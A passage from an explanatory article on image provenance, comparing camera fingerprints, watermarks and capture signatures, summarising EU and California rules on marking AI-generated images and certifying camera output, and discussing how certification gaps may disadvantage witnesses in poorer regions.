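Sensor noise doesn't have this advantage. An examiner who looks for camera noise in general is testing the pixels, so the theorem applies directly. A particular camera's fingerprint works a little like a key, but strangers can copy it and the camera's owner always has it.

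A secret key helps to stop strangers from creating a watermark, but destroying one doesn't require the key. A watermark can also be transferred to another picture, whereas a signature is tied to the hash of a single picture. Tripwire-WM uses a summary of the content to try to tie the watermark to its picture in the same way, though only to roughly what the picture shows.

### What the laws require, and from when

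Legislators began by regulating AI generators. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI, not camera makers, to mark their output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect that it is artificial. This requirement began to apply at the start of August 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*). Google signed the accompanying code of practice in July, but Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, warned that overlapping labels could confuse the people they are meant to help.

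California moved its start date to match. According to the National Law Review, the state's AI Transparency Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to embed a hidden disclosure in generated content and offer a free detection tool. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes an amendment, SB 1000, that took effect on 30 September. The amendment rewrote several of these duties and removed the exemption for systems with fewer than a million monthly users, so small generators that are publicly accessible in the state now have to comply.

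An earlier amendment, AB 853 of 2025, extended the law beyond generators. From 1 January 2027, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, sites that host generative systems must not knowingly offer any that add no disclosure. This would remove some of the easy sources of unmarked generators, but it would not affect copies people have already downloaded or sites that ignore Californian law.

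The duty for cameras comes last and covers devices first produced for sale in California on or after 1 January 2028. Mayer Brown (2025) lists cameras, phones and voice recorders among them. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3* requires a device to embed a hidden disclosure by default and offer an option to include the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date, but does not list the owner's name.

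The listed items don't include a signature, and makers have to comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards. A maker that follows C2PA would sign the record, but the section doesn't specify how well the device has to protect the key or where in the camera the signing has to happen. Apple's Reference mode, which owners have to turn on, would probably not satisfy the "by default" rule on its own.

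The worked case suggests that the combined rules would not allow the "large-scale classification of content as either authentic or artificial" predicted in *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis for the California Legislature. Even with 90% of photographs signed and 95% of generated images marked, 80 of the 1,000 pictures have neither a signature nor a mark, and 60 of those are genuine photographs.

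### Who pays for certified photographs

The case for certifying photographs began with people whose genuine pictures others had dismissed. Gregory recalls starting to build capture tools with colleagues at WITNESS about fifteen years ago, after a wave of claims that real footage from places such as Syria was fake. A signature made at capture gives such witnesses evidence to present, but the absence of a watermark doesn't help them, because any kind of forgery can also lack one.

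For years, many witnesses won't have a phone that signs its pictures. If every new phone signed its pictures from 2028 and owners replaced a fifth of all phones each year, 67% of phones would sign after five years and 89% after ten. These figures are optimistic for the world as a whole, since the Californian rule applies to devices sold in California. They are also for signatures at the moment of capture, before any upload strips them.

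People who can't afford a recent phone, or who turned signing off because a record of time and device could endanger them, would be overrepresented among those whose photographs are unsigned. Suppose that 90% of photographs are signed overall but only 10% in a poor region, and that the other figures from the worked case hold there. An unmarked picture from that region then has an 18% probability of being generated. A foreign editor who applies the overall figure of 67% will reject genuine pictures from places where few others are available.

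Certification also gives manufacturers power over what counts as proven. When Nikon withdrew its certificates, honest photographers lost their proof. Apple's servers must develop a reference image, and Apple can revoke it. Independent capture apps, such as ProofMode, which came out of work at WITNESS and the Guardian Project, reduce dependence on manufacturers. But an app on an older phone receives its pixels from the operating system, so its record is easier to falsify than one made in the sensor.

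The owner of an old camera can still lend it to the editor for a fingerprint test. The test works best on old cameras, but it can't show that she didn't plant the fingerprint in the image herself. It is also slow, so it suits single important pictures, and it requires her to come forward, which a frightened witness may not want to do.
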